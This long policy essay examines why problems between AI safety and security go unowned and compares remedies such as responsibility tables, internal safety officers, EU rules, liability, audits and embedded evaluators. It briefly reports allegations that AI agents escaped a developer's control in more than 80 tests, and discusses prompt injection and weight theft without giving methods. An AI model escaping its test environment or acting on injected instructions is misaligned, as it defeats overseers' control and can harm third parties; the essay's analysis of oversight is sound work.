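These ratios don't show that reviewers prefer attack papers, because Zhang counted the papers that surveys cited, not those that researchers submitted. If researchers write twice as many attack papers as defence papers because attack papers are easier to write, impartial reviewers would accept twice as many too. The choice of surveys also affects the ratios, since the most lopsided survey, with more than 34 attack papers for every defence paper, was about a type of attack.

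Zhang put papers whose main contribution was neither attack nor defence into a third category and left them out of his analysis. The weight-theft project would fall into that category because it checks whether other people's conclusions still hold when one of their assumptions fails. Researchers may get little credit for such checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is very small, and replications usually appear after the paper they test, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that few people do such checks.

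Luck probably matters more than prejudice at this stage. In 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same 882 submissions, and one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Authors can also resubmit. As an invented example, suppose a conventional paper has a 25% chance at each conference and this one has 20%. After three attempts, the chances of at least one acceptance are 58% and 49%. A modest bias against the project would mostly delay its publication, perhaps by a year, which matters more to a doctoral student than to a professor.

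### In front of a grant panel

The pair need money for computing and a research assistant. Their proposal may go to a panel of alignment researchers who can't judge whether the theft estimates are realistic, or to security researchers who don't see why a safety case matters.

The best-known evidence of a penalty for interdisciplinary proposals comes from Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua (2016). They studied 18,476 proposals, both successful and unsuccessful, submitted to a major Australian funding programme over five years. Applicants had listed each proposal's research fields and the share of the work in each. Bromham and colleagues arranged the fields in a tree by how closely they were related, and scored a proposal as more interdisciplinary if it divided its work evenly between distant branches. Proposals with higher scores were less likely to get funding. The pattern remained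 after the researchers allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

Grant panels may be too hard on proposals that span distant fields. Albert Banal-Estañol, Inés Macho-Stadler and David Pérez-Castrillo (2019) studied data from Britain's main funder of engineering and physical science. They found that teams with more diverse knowledge and skills were less likely to win grants, but those that won generally did better afterwards. This pattern would be expected if the panels had been too hard on diverse teams, rather than if those teams' proposals were simply worse.

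A later study by Ye Sun and colleagues (2021) used data on 44,419 British research grants to compare researchers whose grants crossed disciplines with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers' papers had less impact at first, but the researchers eventually won more grants and more money. This doesn't contradict Bromham's result, because the data covered only grants that researchers had won and so left out anyone who failed to get a first interdisciplinary grant and gave up.

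An evaluator's unfamiliarity with a subject can also help an applicant. In an experiment at an American medical school, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to proposals. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, but also to proposals close to their own expertise, presumably because they could see the flaws. If a project combines alignment and security, the alignment researchers on a panel might therefore judge the alignment half more harshly than the security half.

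The weight-theft project might not count as very interdisciplinary, because the Australian codes of that period classed both artificial intelligence and computer security as branches of computing. Bromham's results suggest that a project that also needs a lawyer or an economist, such as one on who should pay for protection against theft by states, would be less likely to get funding.

### Where AI safety money and staff go

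Figures for funding and staff in AI safety are rough and seldom separate the areas that matter here. An unofficial 2025 estimate puts about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in the rest of the field, including policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The largest technical categories are language-model safety, interpretability and a miscellaneous group that combines research on attacks with research on supervising advanced models, so the estimate doesn't show how many people work between safety and security. Counts of AI safety organisations also provide little information about security teams inside companies.

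Funding figures are no clearer. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for funders and grant seekers, warns that its numbers are often best guesses and that it may count money twice when one funder gives to another. Its tables list funders rather than research topics. Individual programmes give some idea of scale. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large private funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on a call covering 21 areas of technical AI safety. The Alignment Project, a joint fund for alignment research run by the UK AI Security Institute, had reached £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants.

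The Alignment Project does welcome other disciplines. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation that takes part, announced four projects that use game theory, statistics and physics, each funded with $165,000 for a year. But applicants can bring a method from another field more easily than they can bring a new problem. A statistician with a new way to test alignment is plainly doing alignment research, while the weight-theft pair would have to persuade the panel that a study of burglars counts.

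### What would the paper do for a career?

Suppose the paper appears and the younger author applies for jobs two years later. The hiring committee looks at where the applicant has published and how often others have cited the work.

Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) studied research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large database covering all disciplines. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant journals. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1% most cited in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected. A committee that judges a paper by its citations after two years may therefore miss its value.

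Results vary widely around the average, and many novel papers never become influential. The weight-theft paper might also fail the test for novelty, because many papers now cite AI and security conferences together. Its question is new, but a reference list may not show that.

Demir and colleagues found a similar delay within security research. The first papers on a topic usually received fewer citations than the follow-up work, and citations peaked shortly before the number of papers did. Publication at a top-ranked venue was associated with about 65 extra citations, in a field where the average paper had 100. So a young researcher does better to join a growing topic and publish at a prestigious conference than to start a new topic and publish elsewhere.

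The strongest evidence about careers comes from biomedical research. Enrico Berkes and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people with doctorates in biomedical fields. Among the 1% whose early work was most interdisciplinary, half had stopped publishing within about eight years. It took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. Those who stayed also tended to become less interdisciplinary, which leaves fewer senior interdisciplinary researchers to train students or sit on panels.

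Researchers who stop publishing on a problem may still be working on it, though, and this matters more in AI than in medicine. An AI company's security team might well hire someone because they wrote the weight-theft paper. That researcher would then have better data and more influence over the company's decisions, but might never publish on the subject again.

### Would better incentives be enough?

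This project might not get done even if the field rewarded it generously. The problem may be too hard, the necessary data may be inside companies, or someone may already have done the work in secret.

The difficulty of a problem better explains why it stays unsolved than why people ignore it. Unlearning, tamper-resistant safeguards and prompt injection are all very hard, and each has attracted dozens of research teams. A rough version of the weight-theft project is easy, since the arithmetic takes an afternoon, although credible inputs are difficult to get.

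Only companies have data on how many attempted thefts they have stopped, who can access their model weights and which internal models lack safeguards. Outsiders can't easily get this data by collaborating with company researchers. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship in 200 hand-picked AI safety papers, found that institutions of different types often work together. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced the most papers, were less central to the network than elite universities, which suggests that their researchers collaborate more among themselves. Companies can choose to share data, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, but they also decide which questions it addresses.

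Secrecy must explain part of the apparent neglect of security. Zhang quotes researchers who were "not aware of industry defense solutions" against several ways of copying a model, and points out that companies have little reason to publish theirs. The best way to tell secret work from missing work is to look at what companies reveal when they open their records. When Anthropic disclosed its open test environments and missing contractor filters in 2026, no secret work had been filling those gaps. But companies rarely announce that a safeguard has worked, so disclosures overstate how often the work is missing.

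The table applies these explanations to five of the problems in earlier sections.

| Problem | Likeliest reason that it goes undone | Would academic credit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights from states | It is hard and expensive, and some of the work is secret | A little, for research on hardware |
| Estimating how theft changes a safety case | The data are inside companies, and the subject suits no conference well | Yes, if companies share data |
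| Testing an open-weight model's worst case before release | Only the developer has the model at that point | Hardly |
| Measuring whether human overseers catch errors | No rule expressly requires it | Yes, since outsiders could run the experiments with a willing deployer |
| Checking that a test environment is isolated | It is routine work that somebody has to remember | No |

Publishing, funding and credit therefore matter most for estimating theft risk and measuring oversight, which require research. They can't explain why staff didn't test a supposedly isolated machine by trying to load a web page from it. No conference would publish the result of that test, but a company doesn't need to publish it for the test to be useful.

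### What people have tried

Organisers have created several places where the fields can meet. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, began in 2023, but Roytburg and Miller's corpus contains only 130 of its papers, compared with 15,407 from NeurIPS. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for both the safety and ethics communities. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study there, complained that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. They proposed joint sessions with mixed panels of reviewers. In 2025 the AI conference ICML hosted a workshop on technical AI governance, which gave engineers working on legal and policy problems somewhere to present their work. Workshop papers usually bring less credit than conference papers, so the workshop helps people meet more than it helps them get jobs.

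Meetings can start collaborations, according to a randomised experiment that Boudreau and colleagues published in 2017. They assigned medical researchers interested in a grant to different rooms for a 90-minute session where people described their ideas. Sharing a room raised the chance that two researchers would apply for a grant together by 75%, although only from 0.16% to 0.28%. The effect was larger for pairs from the same specialty, so organisers who want security and alignment researchers to work together may have to pair them deliberately.

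Joint funding calls such as the Alignment Project do more to change incentives, because governments, companies and charities put money into one fund and applicants need to persuade only one panel. The awards are too recent to judge by their results. A fair evaluation would also include the rejected applicants, as Bromham's study did, and check whether proposals that fall between fields were funded less often than the rest.

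Fellowships can bring technical expertise into government without relying on papers or academic credit. TechCongress places technologists in US congressional offices, and through it the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian joined Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2017. That July, Wyden urged the Department of Homeland Security to make federal agencies adopt DMARC, an existing standard that helps block forged email, and the department ordered them to do so in October. The fix was well known and the department had the authority to require it, so a technically informed push may have been all that was missing. However, this is a single success, and officials might have acted without Wyden's urging.

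The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar programme that focuses strongly on AI. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had funded it, and quoted critics who feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards the funder's view of AI risk. A subtler danger for unowned problems is that most of the fellows may come from one technical community. They would then bring its assumptions about other fields with them, and an office that has hired an alignment specialist may think it has security covered.

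## Who could be made responsible, and would it work?

Someone has to be assigned to test whether a supposedly isolated machine can load a web page, because better rewards for researchers would not get anyone to do it. Proposals for assigning such jobs range from a table attached to a contract to a lawsuit by the state of California, and several only name who is responsible.

Making someone responsible for a problem works only if they have the authority, information and means to deal with it, and if failure has a consequence. For example, a person responsible for making sure that an AI assistant's filters cover every route of access needs the power to block the launch of an unfiltered product, a full list of routes (including the ones contractors use), and staff who can test each route. This person or the company must also face a consequence if a route turns out to be unprotected, or work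 with a deadline will keep taking priority.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* supports the first two conditions. It cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that an organisation is coherently accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. In AI supply chains the two tend to be separated. Developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while customers know how they use the models but may never hear about the failures. Means belong on the list because a regulator can have legal powers but lack the expertise to use them, as happened with the insurer AIG.

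Making a company face consequences for harm is harder than it sounds. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The first three happen only after harm has begun, so they encourage a company to take care only if the people harmed can find the company and make it respond. A large business customer may be able to do both, but an individual user usually can't tell which company supplied which part of a product.

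### Tables borrowed from cloud computing

Cloud providers publish "shared responsibility" tables. In Amazon's version, Amazon secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers' systems separate, and customers secure their own data, accounts and settings. Microsoft already publishes a similar table for AI.

Many cloud customers did not understand their security responsibilities. In a 2020 survey by Oracle and the consultancy KPMG, only 8% of IT security executives said they fully understood the shared-responsibility model. Oracle sells cloud services and KPMG sells advice, so both had a reason to emphasise the confusion, and "fully" is a demanding word. Still, the respondents were specialists, who would be expected to understand the model better than most customers.

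Even a customer who understands the table can be the wrong party to rely on. In 2019 an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One and copied data about roughly 106 million people from Amazon's storage. The firewall was on the customer's side of the table, and the bank's regulator fined Capital One $80 million. Two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, because its competitors had built in protection against this kind of attack and Amazon hadn't. Amazon released such a protection that November. Amazon could make the attack harder for every customer at once, while each customer could fix only its own firewall.

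Similarly, in 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to get into customer accounts at the data company Snowflake. The affected customers had not turned on a second login check. Investigators notified about 165 organisations, and Snowflake later made the check the default for new accounts.

A table therefore provides some information but no authority or means to act, and it has consequences only if a contract refers to it. It is still worth the small effort of making one for AI agents, provided it has a row for checking the assembled system, which the Frontier Model Forum's list of roles lacks. Whoever writes the table should also ask which party could fix each problem for everyone, not just which party is responsible for it.

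### An owner inside the company

An integrating safety officer would be responsible for the points where teams depend on each other. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme comes close to this. It began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people. Under SUBSAFE, a project manager controls the budget and schedule but may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another group checks the evidence that the work was done properly. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

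This is a good record, though other improvements in submarine design must have contributed. SUBSAFE also has a narrow purpose, keeping water out and getting the boat back to the surface, and submarines change slowly, whereas an AI company changes its models every few months. The certificate is worth copying because a submarine doesn't dive without one, so the technical authority doesn't have to persuade the project manager each time.

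Banks divide risk management into "three lines". Operating staff own the risks they create, a risk department sets limits and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. In 2023 the legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed the model for AI companies, partly to find risks that nobody covers. The model has a discouraging history in banking, where a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

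Britain responded by making senior bank managers personally accountable. Since 2016, each has had a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine a manager who fails to take reasonable steps in that area. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, Sabis, and many of them could not use their accounts. The regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank supervised Sabis properly or got adequate assurance that Sabis was ready. An AI company that leaves a tester to isolate its models is in much the same position as TSB. However, the regulator took five years to fine Abarca, and such fines have been rare.

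A company can also publish goals that bind several departments. Anthropic describes its safety roadmap as a "forcing function" for people who have to coordinate across reporting lines. Every full-time employee and the board can read the unredacted version, which helps keep them informed. An integrating officer would need central records of AI development. One of the roadmap's goals is to have such records for all critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

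Public goals put only weak pressure on a company, because it can change them and missing one mostly causes embarrassment. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its long-range security research from 15 May to 30 September, to free resources for more ordinary improvements. It also decided against a new public goal on data retention, reasoning that other internal processes would keep that work going. Both decisions may well be right, but outsiders can't inspect those processes.

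### What European law assigns

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act determines who counts as the provider of a high-risk system when several companies have worked on it. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or puts a system that wasn't high-risk to a high-risk use. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but must still supply information and reasonable technical access and help. It has no such duty if it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system, so a sentence in the terms of service may be enough to avoid it. Component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider on what information and access they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

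Unlike a responsibility table, Article 25 requires companies to pass on information. But it does not help them meet their duties, and a small software firm that adapts a large model for hiring may take on those of a provider with few of a provider's resources. Article 25 is also part of the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 at the earliest. Gardhouse and colleagues add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Article 25 would probably not apply to an ordinary email assistant.

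The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks developers that sign it to assign four jobs for systemic risk within the company: oversight by a board-level body, ownership by the managers whose work creates the risk, support and monitoring by someone such as a chief risk officer, and assurance by internal or external auditors. This is the "three lines" model used by banks, with the board added. Unlike most such schemes, the Code also tells the company to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information.

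As written, that meets three of the conditions, and fines meet the fourth. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's duties. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A rule about assigning jobs inside one company also won't reveal when the company and its outside tester each expect the other to check a connection.

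### Making the cheapest preventer pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that injected instructions in an email assistant will cost its 1,000 users $2 million a year. The model's developer could halve the loss by spending $5 million on training. The application's builder could prevent 90% of it by spending $100,000 to restrict outgoing links. The users could halve it by each spending $800 worth of time checking what the assistant does, for a total of $800,000. If the builder has to pay for the losses, it will spend $100,000 to save $1.8 million. If the developer has to pay, it will leave the model as it is, because the training costs more than it saves.

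A court would rarely know these figures, which change with the technology. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore proposed an easier test in 1972, which is to find who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. This is close to asking who has the information and the authority.

California made a related argument when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contends that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It is surely cheaper for OpenAI to isolate its tests than for every website to prepare for an attack by hundreds of agents.

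California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about how closely it controlled its tests. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control in tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court had ruled on any of the claims as of 17 November. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That reply does little to answer the charge that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. But if the state sues the company that has published the most about its failures, others may publish less.

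California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could instead count each misleading statement as a violation. California also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies would matter much more.

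Strict liability would make a developer pay for every harm its agents cause, however careful it had been. Neither of California's claims would impose it. Florida has invoked strict liability, along with negligence, in a suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability for companies that deploy agents as an open question. It warns that businesses might avoid agents if they can't trace or insure the risk, though it also promotes its own registration system as the solution.

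Liability works worst for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident has probability p and causes a loss L, and the company's assets are W, the most it expects to pay is

p × min(L, W)

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss to society of $1 billion. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $100 million on a precaution that would remove the risk. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy: punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The suit over Hugging Face has some of the same effect, since it concerns an attack that did limited damage.

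### Outside checkers

Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. It applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each company must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that the company follows it. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the framework must cover, among other things, the protection of unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The same auditor will therefore review both weight security and model behaviour.

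The auditor's report goes to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Penalties can reach $3 million per violation, but private citizens can't sue under the law.

These audits are limited in two ways. The auditor checks the company only against the company's own framework, so a developer that doesn't claim to stop state-backed thieves can pass without stopping them. The framework also covers only catastrophic risk, which excludes harms such as stolen invoices. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

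The industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House replied that small specialist firms and large accountancy firms could already do the work. TechNet's argument is stronger, at least for now, because an accountant can verify that a company held its scheduled security review without being able to tell whether the review was any good.

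Who pays the auditor may matter even more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a randomised experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. For the other group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Illinois has each AI developer hire its own auditor.

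California has started with the question of who is qualified to verify AI. Senate Bill 813, signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which the state must start certifying by January 2028. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Neither law gives verifiers or auditors the power to stop anything. A lack of resources could also compromise their independence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, more than most non-profits could have paid themselves. OpenAI provided the credits free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

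The only federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer instead of visiting once a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see tests as they happen and talk to staff who would not put their doubts in writing. Their agreement with the company would determine whether they could halt a test.

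Bank supervisors have placed examiners inside banks for decades. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades run largely from London. *The New York Times* reported that American regulators had about 110 examiners inside the bank, but none in the unit that made the trades, which few people had thought of as risky. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic could have missed the contractors' platforms in the same way, because the company's own risk assessors had not thought of them. Embedded evaluators should be free to choose where they look.

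### Work that no company will pay for

Protection against state-backed thieves may cost more than any one developer can justify to its investors. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked public-private investment partnerships sixth in importance. The paper also proposes adapting personnel vetting for people with access to sensitive AI systems.

Public institutes can also do research that everybody would use, such as work on durable safeguards or common tests for watermarks. The UK's AI Security Institute has expertise and public money, but no legal power to stop a release. This isn't necessarily a flaw if another body has that power, because companies may show more to an institute that can't punish them.

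The American nuclear industry's own inspection body needed a government regulator's backing to make one company act on its criticisms. Power companies created the body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

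### How the proposals compare

The table assesses the proposals against four of the problems. "Names an owner" means the proposal identifies someone as responsible for the problem without giving them much more ability to solve it.

| Proposal | Theft of weights | Safety training that others can remove | Prompt injection | Legal duties without a reliable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-responsibility table | Names an owner, the developer, who has already accepted the job | Helps customers of paid fine-tuning; no use against anonymous modifiers | Helps if it has a row for the assembled system | Does not reach it |
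| Internal owner with power to stop work | Reaches theft by criminals and insiders, but not by the strongest states | Reaches the decision to release and the testing before it | Reaches it at the company that connects the agent | Can have results measured, but not invent a method |
| Article 25 and the Code | The Code reaches it at large developers | Misses most small modifications | Article 25 misses most email assistants | Names an owner |
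| Liability | Weak, because thefts may stay secret and harm may exceed assets | Reaches businesses that a court can find | Reaches it where a victim can trace the loss | Punishes failure without supplying a method |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Reach it, but Illinois audits test only what the company promised | Reach it if the framework covers testing before release | Mostly outside the Illinois audits | Can measure how well a method works |
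| Public institutes and joint bodies | The best fit for theft by states | Can fund research and independent tests | Can run common tests | The best fit, since they can develop methods and benchmarks |

The new laws concentrate on catastrophes and high-risk uses, so they help least with prompt injection in everyday products. Making someone inside the company responsible for it and imposing legal liability would probably help most. No proposal would hold accountable an anonymous person who strips the safety training from an open-weight model, so developers have to address that risk when they decide whether to release the model.

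### When an owner makes things worse

A single owner can become a bottleneck. If requests arrive at random at an average of λ a week, and a safety officer can handle an average of μ a week, then in a standard queueing model the average time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) weeks. An officer who can handle 10 requests a week and gets 8 will take half a week on average. With 9.5 requests, the average rises to two weeks, and product teams start looking for ways to avoid asking. The officer therefore needs deputies, and should have to approve only changes that could break an assumption the safety case depends on, such as opening a new route to the model.

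The owner can also become a scapegoat. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety management. The company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its computer was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. The four conditions are some protection against this, because they require that anyone who faces a consequence for failing also has the authority, information and means to succeed.

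Two owners might seem safer than one. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlap between agencies, which reformers usually see as waste, makes government more reliable. If two independent checkers each miss 4% of faults, only 0.16% of faults (0.04²) will get past both.

Scott Sagan, who studies accidents with nuclear weapons, replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards can make a site less secure. They may all fail for the same reason, each may relax because the others are there, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. John Darley and Bibb Latané measured the second effect in 1968 by letting students overhear what sounded like a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help during the seizure. This fell to 62% of those who thought there was one other listener, and 31% of those who thought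 there were four. If listeners acted independently at these rates, the chance that at least one went for help would be 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, with two listeners and about 84% with five, so extra listeners would have made almost no difference.

Professional checkers may relax less than students who have no assigned duty. In Landau's example, the pair would still do better than one careful checker as long as each missed less than 20% of faults. For AI, a bigger worry is that both checkers will miss the same faults. If the second checker also misses three out of every four faults that the first misses, adding it reduces the share of faults missed only from 4% to about 3%. Duplicate checks are therefore worthwhile when they use different methods and each checker has a separate duty. To check that a test environment is isolated, for example, the outside tester could examine the network settings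 while the developer tries to load a web page from inside.

Making someone responsible for a problem doesn't give them a method for solving it. If no method exists, penalising them for failing mostly encourages them to hide the failure. It makes more sense to hold them to what they can do, which is to measure the risk, report it honestly and keep the system away from uses where a failure would be intolerable. For example, since nobody can promise that an email assistant will resist every prompt injection, its owner can refuse to connect it to the payroll system.
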